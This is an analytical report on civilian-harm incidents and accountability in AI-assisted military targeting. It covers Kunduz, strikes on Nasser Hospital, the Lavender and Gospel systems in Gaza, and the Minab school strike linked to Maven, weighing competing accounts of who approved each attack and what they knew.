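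US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* states that some of those involved broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command. None faced criminal charges. The Pentagon reasoned that the term war crime is "typically reserved for intentional acts" (KPBS, 2016), a view that a later section examines. The United States made condolence payments of $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. MSF replied that it could not understand why the attack was not called off.

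### Nasser Hospital: approval for one weapon, attack with another

On 25 August 2025, Israeli tank shells hit Nasser Hospital, the main hospital in southern Gaza. The first strike killed Hussam al-Masri, a Reuters cameraman, and another person. Journalists and rescue workers ran up an external staircase to help, and about eight minutes later the army fired again. The Los Angeles Times reported 22 deaths, 20 of them from the second strike.

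The army presented its first findings the next day. Soldiers of the Golani Brigade had fired to destroy what they took to be a Hamas camera observing Israeli troops. According to Ynetnews' *IDF probe finds troops acted without authorization in Gaza hospital strike*, the soldiers lacked the required authorisation and used shells when they should have used precision weapons. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said forces may attack a hospital only with approval from the high command or after extensive precautions, and never with unguided fire.

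The army's written statement, quoted in JNS's *IDF* (2025), was more cautious. According to the statement, Zamir ordered a further examination of "gaps" in decisions in the field and in the authorisation process, including the approval and timing of the ammunition. This wording leaves open whether the soldiers had no approval, had approval for something else, or acted on an outdated approval.

A year later, a soldier and a former military official gave the Associated Press an account that best fits the second possibility. They said a high-ranking officer had approved a precision weapon against the camera, but the drone attempt failed for unknown reasons. The division commander then approved an alternative, according to the soldier, who did not say what it was. It remains unclear who chose tank shells. Both sources spoke anonymously, and the AP could confirm only some of the soldier's account.

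If they are right, several people approved an attack on the camera, but perhaps nobody senior approved the attack that took place. Oded Ailam, a former Mossad counterterrorism chief, told the AP that a significant change of method must fall within the original order or be approved again, particularly if it could increase the risk to civilians. A tank shell fired at a staircase full of people does not carry the same risk as a small precision weapon aimed at a camera, so the harm forecast for the precision weapon cannot justify firing the shell.

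The stated reason for the attack has also weakened. The camera belonged to al-Masri, and the soldier said the military found no evidence linking it to Hamas. Officials had cited "suspicious behavior", but their only example was a towel over the camera and the man filming. Al-Masri regularly covered his equipment with a white cloth to protect it from sun and dust. *Visual evidence upends Israel's official story for deadly attack on Nasser hospital*, a Reuters analysis published by L'Orient Today (2025), reports that Israeli forces used drone footage to plan the attack. People mistook an ordinary sight for a threat and acted on it, the kind of error that critics fear from image-recognition software.

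The army might have corrected the error by telephoning the hospital. *Independent investigation suggests a war crime in the killing of journalists*, an Arabic summary in Shorouk News, reports The Independent's finding that the army had staff members' numbers but did not contact the hospital about the camera. The first approval, a failed drone attempt and a second approval all took time, which weakens any argument Israel could make that a camera directing fire at its troops left no time for a warning. The AP had also repeatedly told the army that its journalists worked at the hospital.

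After the strike, the army also said that six of the dead had links to Hamas. One of the six names was not on the hospital's casualty list, and two belonged to medical or emergency workers. The soldier said that none of the six was the intended target. Even if all six had been fighters, that would not justify the approval, because its legality depends on the information available to the commander before the attack.

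No one had been held accountable by the first anniversary. The army told the AP that it was still examining the incident and would pass its findings to military prosecutors, who would decide whether to open a criminal investigation. It gave no date. *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings* (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026) reports that on 19 August, shortly before the anniversary, the same prosecutors opened two criminal investigations into other incidents and closed the files on a strike that hit World Central Kitchen and on two incidents involving MSF.

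### November 2026: a planned strike and a disputed warning

Israel attacked Nasser Hospital again on 12 November 2026, this time deliberately and from the air. According to Gaza's Health Ministry, the strike hit the surgical wing and killed six people, including a surgeon and a 13-year-old boy (Los Angeles Times, *Israeli strike on Gaza hospital kills 6 people*, 2026). The army said it was aiming at Muhammad Abu Ismail, a Hamas brigade commander who had turned part of the hospital into a headquarters. He was not among the dead. Four days later the army named three other Hamas members it said the strike had killed (Fabian, *IDF*, Times of Israel).

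If the army's description is accurate, the use of the hospital was a harmful act under Article 19, but the AP noted that the military gave no evidence for that description. According to The Dispute Index's *Israeli strike on Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis, November 2026* (2026), which collects statements from both sides, MSF had suspended some of its work at Nasser in January after reporting armed men in other parts of the compound, but it could not say who they were.

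The two sides disagree more sharply about the warning. The army says it demanded "on several occasions, including recently" that military activity at the hospital stop. JNS's *IDF* (2026) describes a call the army published, in which an officer told a senior Gaza health official that Israel would act inside hospitals if Hamas kept using them. The hospital's director and MSF say there was no warning before the attack. Both accounts could be true if Israel gave general warnings earlier and none that night. Whether general warnings satisfy Article 19 depends on whether they identified Nasser and allowed a reasonable time to respond. As JNS describes it, the call concerned hospitals in general and set no deadline.

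It is not publicly known who approved this attack either. Ben Kimon and Eichner (2026), in the Hebrew report *A central figure on the second floor*, write that the fire centre of Israel's Southern Command ran the operation from start to finish, but this does not establish which officer approved it. In the Hebrew article *When terrorists turn a hospital into a terror facility* (Cohen, 2026), Maurice Hirsch, a former head of Israeli military prosecutions in the West Bank, said that attacks on sensitive sites such as hospitals need a higher level of approval.

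### Hypothetical: an AI system flags a hospital as a command post

In this invented case, an American force is fighting near a city hospital, but nobody is firing from the hospital itself. An AI decision-support system combines intercepted radio traffic with drone video of armed men at a side entrance. It labels the east wing a probable enemy command post and ranks it third on a list of proposed targets.

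The table lists what must happen before the force may attack. The law of armed conflict requires most of these findings. American orders and policy require the change of no-strike status and set the level of the approver, so a commander could satisfy the law and still lack the authority to strike.

| Finding or approval | What the AI output can inform | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|
| The building's identity | Match its coordinates with the no-strike list and raise an alarm | Intelligence staff confirm that the list is current and that everyone means the same building |
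| An act harmful to the enemy | Show patterns in radio traffic and movement | The commander, with intelligence and legal advice, decides whether the men are guards, patients or a headquarters staff |
| A military objective | Estimate the wing's role in enemy operations | The commander judges whether attacking it would bring a definite military advantage |
| A warning and time to comply | Suggest contacts, translate the message and estimate how long evacuation would take | The commander sets the time limit, and an officer makes sure the hospital has received the message |
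| A finding that the warning failed | Compare activity before and after the deadline | Staff examine new evidence, because the original label predates the warning |
| A change in no-strike status | Assemble the file | The authority named in orders agrees to the change |
| Precautions | Compare weapons, angles and times of day | The commander chooses the least harmful feasible option, which may be to wait or send troops |
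| Proportionality | Forecast deaths and damage | The commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage |
| Approval of the attack | Send the file to the right office | An officer with sufficient authority approves this target, this weapon and this period of time |
| A last check before firing | Report changes in the live video | The crew identify the building again, and crew and commander stop if the facts have changed |

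The harmful act is the hardest finding to establish. The system has detected radio signals and armed men, and "command post" is an inference from them. A hospital with its own security guards and a busy ambulance radio could produce much the same data. A confidence score of 95 per cent would not show which of the two it is unless someone had tested the system on guarded hospitals, which are probably rare in its training data. The reviewer needs evidence from another source, such as a witness or an intercepted order, and must check that it is independent. An analyst's report based on the same radio traffic would only repeat the inference. The hospital's patient records might help, but access to them requires separate permission, which a later section covers.

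Even when an AI system correctly labels a hospital as an enemy command post, the law requires a warning before an attack. Supporters of faster targeting could object that the warning lets the enemy commander escape, which it often will, but the law accepts that outcome. The self-defence exception is unlikely to apply, because a command post that directs operations elsewhere is not firing on the troops outside. If the enemy leaves before the deadline, the hospital keeps its protection and the force may not attack it, even though the AI recommendation was correct when the system made it.

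## Human approval of Lavender and Gospel targets in Gaza

The approval process for a hospital strike is designed for officers who consider one building at a time. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that the Israeli military fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza, about 600 a day, in the seven weeks after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Intelligence staff used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to help find targets. The military maintains that people made every decision. Six Israeli intelligence officers have described approvals that took seconds and relied on permissions their superiors had already given.

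### What the two systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems in 2024 and described Gospel as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One image-recognition program searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets. An analyst vets each proposal. If it passes, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", a database of places and people to attack. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

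Lavender's developers trained it on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it looks for people with the same characteristics in the rest of the population. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call based on the six officers' testimony, reports that almost everyone in Gaza received a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses, though people fleeing a war often change both. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers, which made the program more likely to pick out civilians with similar patterns of communication.

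Whoever set the score above which Lavender marked people for attack was making a targeting decision about thousands of people at once. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that the number of people above this threshold changed constantly and peaked at 37,000. When targets ran out, the army attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police and civil defence staff.

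### The approval sequence the officers described

In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, who were few enough to investigate individually. Analysts needed at least two independent sources to add a target to the bank, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the target. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. There were tens of thousands of them, and Israeli intelligence had not been tracking most of them.

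According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender names by hand about two weeks into the war and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without asking why the system had chosen a person or looking at the raw intelligence.

For a junior suspect, the officer's only remaining identity check was to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake. B. did the check by listening to a voice recording. He spent about 20 seconds on each name, did dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". B. presumably had other duties, but 60 names at that speed take only 20 minutes, which suggests that the check was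 short mainly because the procedure required so little.

A program called Where's Daddy? tracked the suspects and alerted an officer when one entered his family home. The officer then had to compare the expected civilian deaths with a preset limit. One source put the limit at 15 for each junior suspect and another at 20. B. recalled that it fell to five for a time and then rose again.

Software also forecast the deaths. It took the number of people who had lived in the building before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had apparently left. Suppose 40 people used to live in a building and 60 per cent of the neighbourhood has fled. The software predicts 16 civilians, which is under a limit of 20. If three displaced families of six have moved in, the true number is 34, but the calculation leaves them out. One source told +972 Magazine that his unit had bombed a house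 without knowing that several families were hiding there.

A strike could come hours after the last check on the target's location. In one case the target was at home at 8 p.m., but he had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. For junior suspects, the army had also stopped checking who had died, so it couldn't learn from the results whether Lavender was still right 90 per cent of the time.

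Sources differ on when the mass bombing of junior suspects took place. An officer called E. said that it lasted only the first week or two. If so, it was ending at about the time the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists. Another source said that targeting expanded to everyone on the list a few weeks into the war, when ground forces entered Gaza. It is therefore uncertain how many strikes relied on the blanket approval.

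### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If the sample's error rate of 10 per cent applied to the longest list, which had 37,000 names, 3,700 of those names would have been wrong. This figure does not estimate how many people the army killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, and no published figure shows how many it did attack. It also excludes relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

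The error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error would put the true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample also tested the list at only one threshold, and a lower threshold would normally produce a larger share of mistakes. The rate also depends on what the reviewers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", which is looser than membership of its military wing. A police officer on the Hamas government's payroll might count as affiliated but still be a civilian under the law of armed conflict.

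Nor does the rate cover mistakes made later in the process. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If the system had the right name in 90 per cent of cases and the phone belonged to that man in 90 per cent of those, officers would be following the right person only 81 per cent of the time. (The second percentage is invented, as nobody has published a real one.)

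### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' description. Their fullest reply, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated 19 October 2026), describes three human decisions. A trained analyst identifies the target after independently examining the basis for any suggestion from the software, an authorised intelligence officer approves that identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, every strike needs its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm, and its procedures do not permit strikes "on a category basis" or allow Gospel or Lavender to be the sole basis for a target.

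In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and said that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. The dispute may be partly about words, since a database can store a model's scores. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that, even on the IDF's description, a machine appears to add people to the database according to preset parameters. But the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He added that people make the final decisions.

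The IDF has changed how it describes Gospel. In a press release of 2 November 2023, quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, it said that the system recommends targets and that the goal was a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and the identification made by a person. It later said that Gospel suggests where an analyst should focus. A match is good evidence for the recommendation if the analyst reaches a conclusion without seeing it, but if the analyst sees it first, a match may only mean that the analyst deferred to it.

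The IDF mostly states what its rules require, while the officers describe what people did. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the rules or superiors relaxed them. The rate at which analysts reject Lavender's suggestions would be the most useful evidence, but the IDF's explanation does not include it.

### What other reporting confirms

Two American newspapers published their own investigations in December 2024. For one of them, Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They also checked the military orders with officers who knew their content. The table compares the main claims.

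| Claim by +972's sources | The IDF's position | Other reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scores people as suspected militants | It is a database and predicts nothing | Three people described the scores to The Washington Post |
| A place on its list could be enough to make someone a target | An analyst must examine each case independently | Three officers told Kingsley that this happened in some units, and a soldier gave The Washington Post a similar account |
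| Officers checked only that the suspect was a man, in about 20 seconds | The same duty of independent examination applies | One person told The Washington Post that this was at times the only check; the 20 seconds rests on B. |
| Superiors fixed a permitted number of civilian deaths in advance | Commanders assess each strike individually | Kingsley reports an order allowing up to 20 |
| The list reached 37,000 names and a sample was 90 per cent accurate | No list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack exists | Both figures rest on +972's sources |

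The newspapers also found that checks varied more than the first testimony suggested. Some officers told Kingsley that they confirmed a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The Washington Post reports that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. It also reports that the army reduced the pieces of human intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction from two to one. The 20-second check probably happened in some units, but it does not fairly describe the whole army.

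These sources were mostly anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three investigations may be less independent than they look. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that Israeli reports about the army must pass military censorship. Readers cannot know what the censor removed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

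### Permission given in advance

The best-supported part of the account, which does not depend on AI, is that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. This included strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier Gaza wars, according to Kingsley, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more. The IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed, called the war unprecedented and said that its methods remained lawful.

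General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American campaign against Islamic State, said that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command, a four-star general, for a strike with an expected toll of 15 civilians. The Israeli order, by contrast, let a mid-ranking officer accept a higher number. Israeli officers still needed senior approval if a target was too close to a school or health facility, though their superiors regularly gave it.

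A preset limit on expected civilian deaths can be lawful and useful. It serves as a ceiling if the officer must still judge whether each attack is worth the expected harm. Under a limit of 20, for example, the officer would refuse an attack expected to kill 12 civilians if the target did not justify that many deaths. Several of +972's sources instead described a standing permission, under which any forecast below the limit was acceptable and nobody weighed the individual case. Twenty deaths cannot be proportionate for every junior fighter regardless of what he does, so a standing permission does not establish that a particular attack is proportionate.

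On 8 October the high command set a daily limit of 500 on the number of civilians that all strikes combined could endanger. Officials described the limit as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, told Kingsley that mid-ranking officers might see it as a quota to fill. The military removed the limit two days after setting it.

If the officers' account is right, superiors had already decided nearly everything a later approver should consider. They determined who counted as a militant by adopting Lavender's lists, set how many civilians could be killed with him, and chose unguided bombs for junior suspects to save expensive munitions. The last officer could check a voice and compare two numbers. He could presumably still refuse, but he would have needed a reason, and the procedure gave him almost no information on which to base one.

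Junior people also made some major decisions. One source said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later thought this was a serious decision to have made alone. A commander would not have learned of it by approving individual strikes.

### Did human approval make the strikes acceptable?

The claim that a human approved every strike may well be true, since even +972's sources describe an officer who checked a name and authorised an attack. This approval step distinguishes Lavender from an autonomous weapon, but its existence doesn't establish whether it could have stopped a mistake.

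B. argued for relying on the system because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Senior commanders with legal advice may also set better rules than exhausted junior officers improvising under pressure, and armies have always worked from standing orders. Another intelligence source argued that junior militants were not worth the time an investigation would take. These points about consistency and scarce staff are reasonable, but they are weaker when the target is a man at home with his family, who is usually not about to attack anyone. An officer could often wait another hour, and the individual check was the only stage at which someone might notice that a name was among the 10 per cent the system got wrong. The 90 per cent accuracy figure was an average, so it is a poor guide to whether the system was right about a particular man who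 scored just above the threshold.

The IDF describes the commander's approval as a second safeguard, but its effectiveness depends on what the commander knows. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a commander who wanted to examine AI-derived targets more closely could not tell from the reports which ones they were.

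Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza*, states that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on these tools' recommendations without sufficient scrutiny and civilians came to harm. Applying that judgment to a particular strike would require the record of that strike. Anna Rosalie Greipl, writing about military AI in general in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), argues that a system's output can influence how people classify someone under the law even when it does not formally decide that person's status. Her example is software that treats an unusual walk as a sign of danger and so marks a disabled civilian as a threat. An officer who shares that assumption is unlikely to catch the error. Greipl thinks giving people more time would help but would probably not be enough.

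Her argument challenges the IDF's strongest assurance, that Lavender is never the sole basis for a target. An analyst who finds a second piece of evidence might read it differently because the system has already marked the man. This tendency is called automation bias, and a later section examines experiments on it. To test the assurance in Gaza, investigators would need to know what each analyst saw, in what order, and how often the second piece of evidence led analysts to reject a target.

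## The school strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. AP (2026), which reconstructed the attack four months later, describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to prepare its attacks on Iran, so the question, as with Lavender, is how much the people who approved the target checked for themselves.

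The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account comes from satellite images, a UN mission, and officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations. These sources broadly agree that American records of the site were out of date, but they give different reasons why the attack went ahead anyway, and each reason would make different people responsible.

### How part of a military compound became a school

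The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. American records listed the site as a naval facility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding that a wall went up there between 2013 and 2016. According to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. In 2022, more walls separated a medical clinic from the buildings around it.

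A school or clinic next to a military base is still protected. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but UN investigators found no evidence that anyone had used the Minab school for military purposes, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, and the analyst's observation never reached the commanders.

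The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The military therefore had good reason to expect old entries in its files on Iran.

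The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, as The Decoder notes. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. If both sets of dates are right, the imagery should have shown signs of a school. An analyst may have taken the site for a naval facility because it was labeled as one, or perhaps nobody looked closely. A 2019 picture could not have shown the clinic's walls, which went up in 2022.

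### How the target reached approval

The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault to open the war. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, nearly three times the daily average for the first 38 days. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

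Planners used Maven, which generated and ranked targets during the operation, according to a March Washington Post report cited in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is close to the number of targets struck, but nothing published shows that the targets struck were the ones Claude suggested.

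Vetting, an optional check by intelligence agencies, was the best chance to catch the stale entry. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Either the agencies vetted the target and missed a school that had been visible for years, or a commander chose to skip the check and investigators would need to ask why.

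Senior commanders then approved the strike. Cohen writes in the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they went ahead despite warnings in key databases that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. The public accounts do not identify the officer who approved this target or describe what that officer saw.

Bloomberg's sources say that two Tomahawks hit the school; according to AP's reconstruction, at least one American missile did. The UN's special rapporteur on education told the Human Rights Council that classes were under way at the time, according to a United Nations transcript. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The missiles therefore seem to have hit the target the planners had chosen,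 whereas at Kunduz the crew fired at a building their commander had not selected.

A cruise missile has no crew to look at the building again before impact, so the last human check comes before launch unless someone is watching the site through another sensor. This makes an error in the target file harder to correct than in an attack by a pilot who can see a playground at the site.

### How many people died

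The prosecutor in Minab gave the most detailed count, with a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician at a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Seventy-three of the pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

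The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives Bloomberg's figures of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Other reported death tolls are higher. In March, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175, as did the special rapporteur. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180.

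Part of the disagreement may have arisen because someone mistook a total of 168 deaths for a count of children, or the reverse. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) gives a reported toll of 168, including pupils, teachers and other staff. Cohen cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people in all. The prosecutor's figure is the easiest to check because it has a breakdown, though it comes from one side in the war.

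### Who could have prevented the strike

#### The staff who used Maven

Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. On this account, a planner who saw no alert beside a target on the screen could conclude that the software had found nothing wrong. That would be reassuring only if the software checked for that kind of problem.

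Palantir told Bloomberg that other people are responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. That could be true even if Bloomberg's sources are right. If Maven was not meant to check the age of intelligence, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist, and investigators would need to find out who had let them believe it did. Those responsible could include their trainers, the officers who set the procedures, and Palantir itself, through its description of what the product did.

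After the attack became public, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A source told Bloomberg that the tools would also "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". Staff had reportedly expected Maven to do roughly this already. The new tools suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they do not prove that the old version was defective, since companies routinely add functions. There are no published figures on how many bad entries the new tools catch, or how often they raise false alarms, which busy staff might learn to ignore.

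#### The commanders who approved it

Two of CNN's sources blamed more senior people. They said that commanders ignored the warnings about old intelligence for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. This is a more serious charge than relying too much on software, because a commander who bypasses a warning has been told of a risk that a planner who trusts Maven may not know about.

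Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have been general notices that much of the data on Iran was old, while the staff expected Maven to pick out the entries that mattered. A commander who is told that hundreds of entries are out of date does not learn that one of them is a school. But he can still order new pictures, or strike the targets with recent intelligence first. How blameworthy the decision was depends partly on how the warning was worded and whether it was attached to the school's entry.

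The military argument for haste on the first day of a war is that a delay gives the enemy time to disperse aircraft, missiles and people. That argument is much weaker for a building, which the enemy cannot move.

According to Reuters, the UN mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately. This helps explain the timing, because planners who believed the commander was there had a reason to strike before he left. The mission's account also involves the people who collected and passed on that intelligence. The old database entry could still have mattered. If planners thought the commander was somewhere in the compound, a file that treated the school as part of the base would have made the school look like a place he might be. No public document confirms that connection, and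 Bloomberg's and CNN's sources focus on the condition of the data.

#### The people who kept the records

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both MIDB and its delayed replacement. When asked about the flaws, a spokesperson spoke in general terms about the thorough analysis that its assigned analysts conduct. Many people share responsibility at this level. The analyst in 2019 noticed the change, but others who reviewed the building did not correct the entry, and officials left the tools unconnected for many years. An inquiry could find a dozen people who each made a small mistake, but no one whose mistake seems large enough to explain the deaths.

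Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, does not accept this as a defence for the command. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

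#### The officials who cut civilian-harm staff

According to NPR, Hegseth "dramatically scaled back" a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Bloomberg's sources also listed cuts in civilian-protection personnel among the causes. Iran's Mehr News Agency, relaying an Iranian newspaper's account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody on the team had examined the Minab site before the attack. Mehr has an obvious interest in the story, so the exact numbers need confirmation from a better source, but they are broadly consistent with the American reports.

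It is hard to know whether a full team would have found the school. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, which is manageable over several weeks of planning but impossible in an afternoon. They might have started with military compounds close to homes and schools, and a public map could then have been enough to identify the school. The cuts also mattered because these staff were there to look for civilians, while most people in a targeting cell look for the enemy.

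Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, made this argument in a resolution to impeach Hegseth in September. According to DeCamp, the resolution links the strike to the dismantling of civilian-harm measures and the removal of the most senior military lawyers. Central Command says it takes civilian harm seriously. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress earlier in the year that the command was working to improve how it limits such harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject.

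These explanations could all be true. An old entry would have done no harm if someone had checked it, and hurried planning might have worked with fewer targets or better records. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders had the clearest opportunity to stop, because they had been warned and had the authority to act, while a junior planner who misunderstood Maven had less warning and less authority.

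### What remains unknown about the AI's part

It is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes, a weak source, attributes that claim to Bloomberg, but the fuller accounts of the inquiry do not confirm it. The word "recommended" would also need explaining, because the site was already in the military's files as a naval facility. Maven may have moved that entry up a list rather than identified a new target, or it may only have displayed the entry to a planner who had already chosen it.

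Claude's role is even less clear. A language model that suggested targets that day could have drawn on the same outdated entry, but the published accounts do not link the choice of the school as a target to the model's output. They also do not report whether Maven had access to the tool that held the 2019 note. If Maven had access, it had the correct information but either did not connect it to the target or did not show it. Without access, no algorithm in Maven could have found the note.

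Cooper has said that AI helps his personnel process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. Nothing in the public record contradicts either statement, but Cooper was describing the command's general practice and Petraeus was giving an opinion. Like the Israeli military's assurances about Lavender, their statements do not show what the approver knew or had time to check.

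Livingstone reports that former officials quoted soon after the attack blamed people, not AI. They are probably right that no machine decided by itself to bomb a school, but the AI system may still have contributed to the human error. Software can make such errors more likely by increasing the number of targets staff must handle, or by presenting an old record in the same clean format as a new one. If people came to expect that the system would warn them, part of the error lies in how the command introduced the system.

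Better software might also have saved the school. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. It would have had a good chance of flagging the school, since the play area had been visible on Google Earth for about nine years. This is a modest use of AI that requires no judgment about whom to attack. It works only if someone must resolve the alert before the strike can go ahead. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed warnings they already had, and they could have bypassed another alert too.

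Investigators could answer most of these questions from Maven's logs, which might show when the site entered the target list, whether a person or an algorithm put it there, what the display contained and who clicked to approve it. It is not publicly known whether logs this detailed exist or whether the inquiry examined them.

### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. Within a week, the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit and achieved, had also indicated US responsibility. By 11 March, two officials had told The Intercept that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion.

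The Pentagon opened a formal investigation that month, led by a general from outside Central Command whom it has not named. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, and the general submitted findings in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", but a Pentagon official called it ongoing in July, and another official did so in October. By then, Bloomberg's sources were saying that it had been almost complete for several months.

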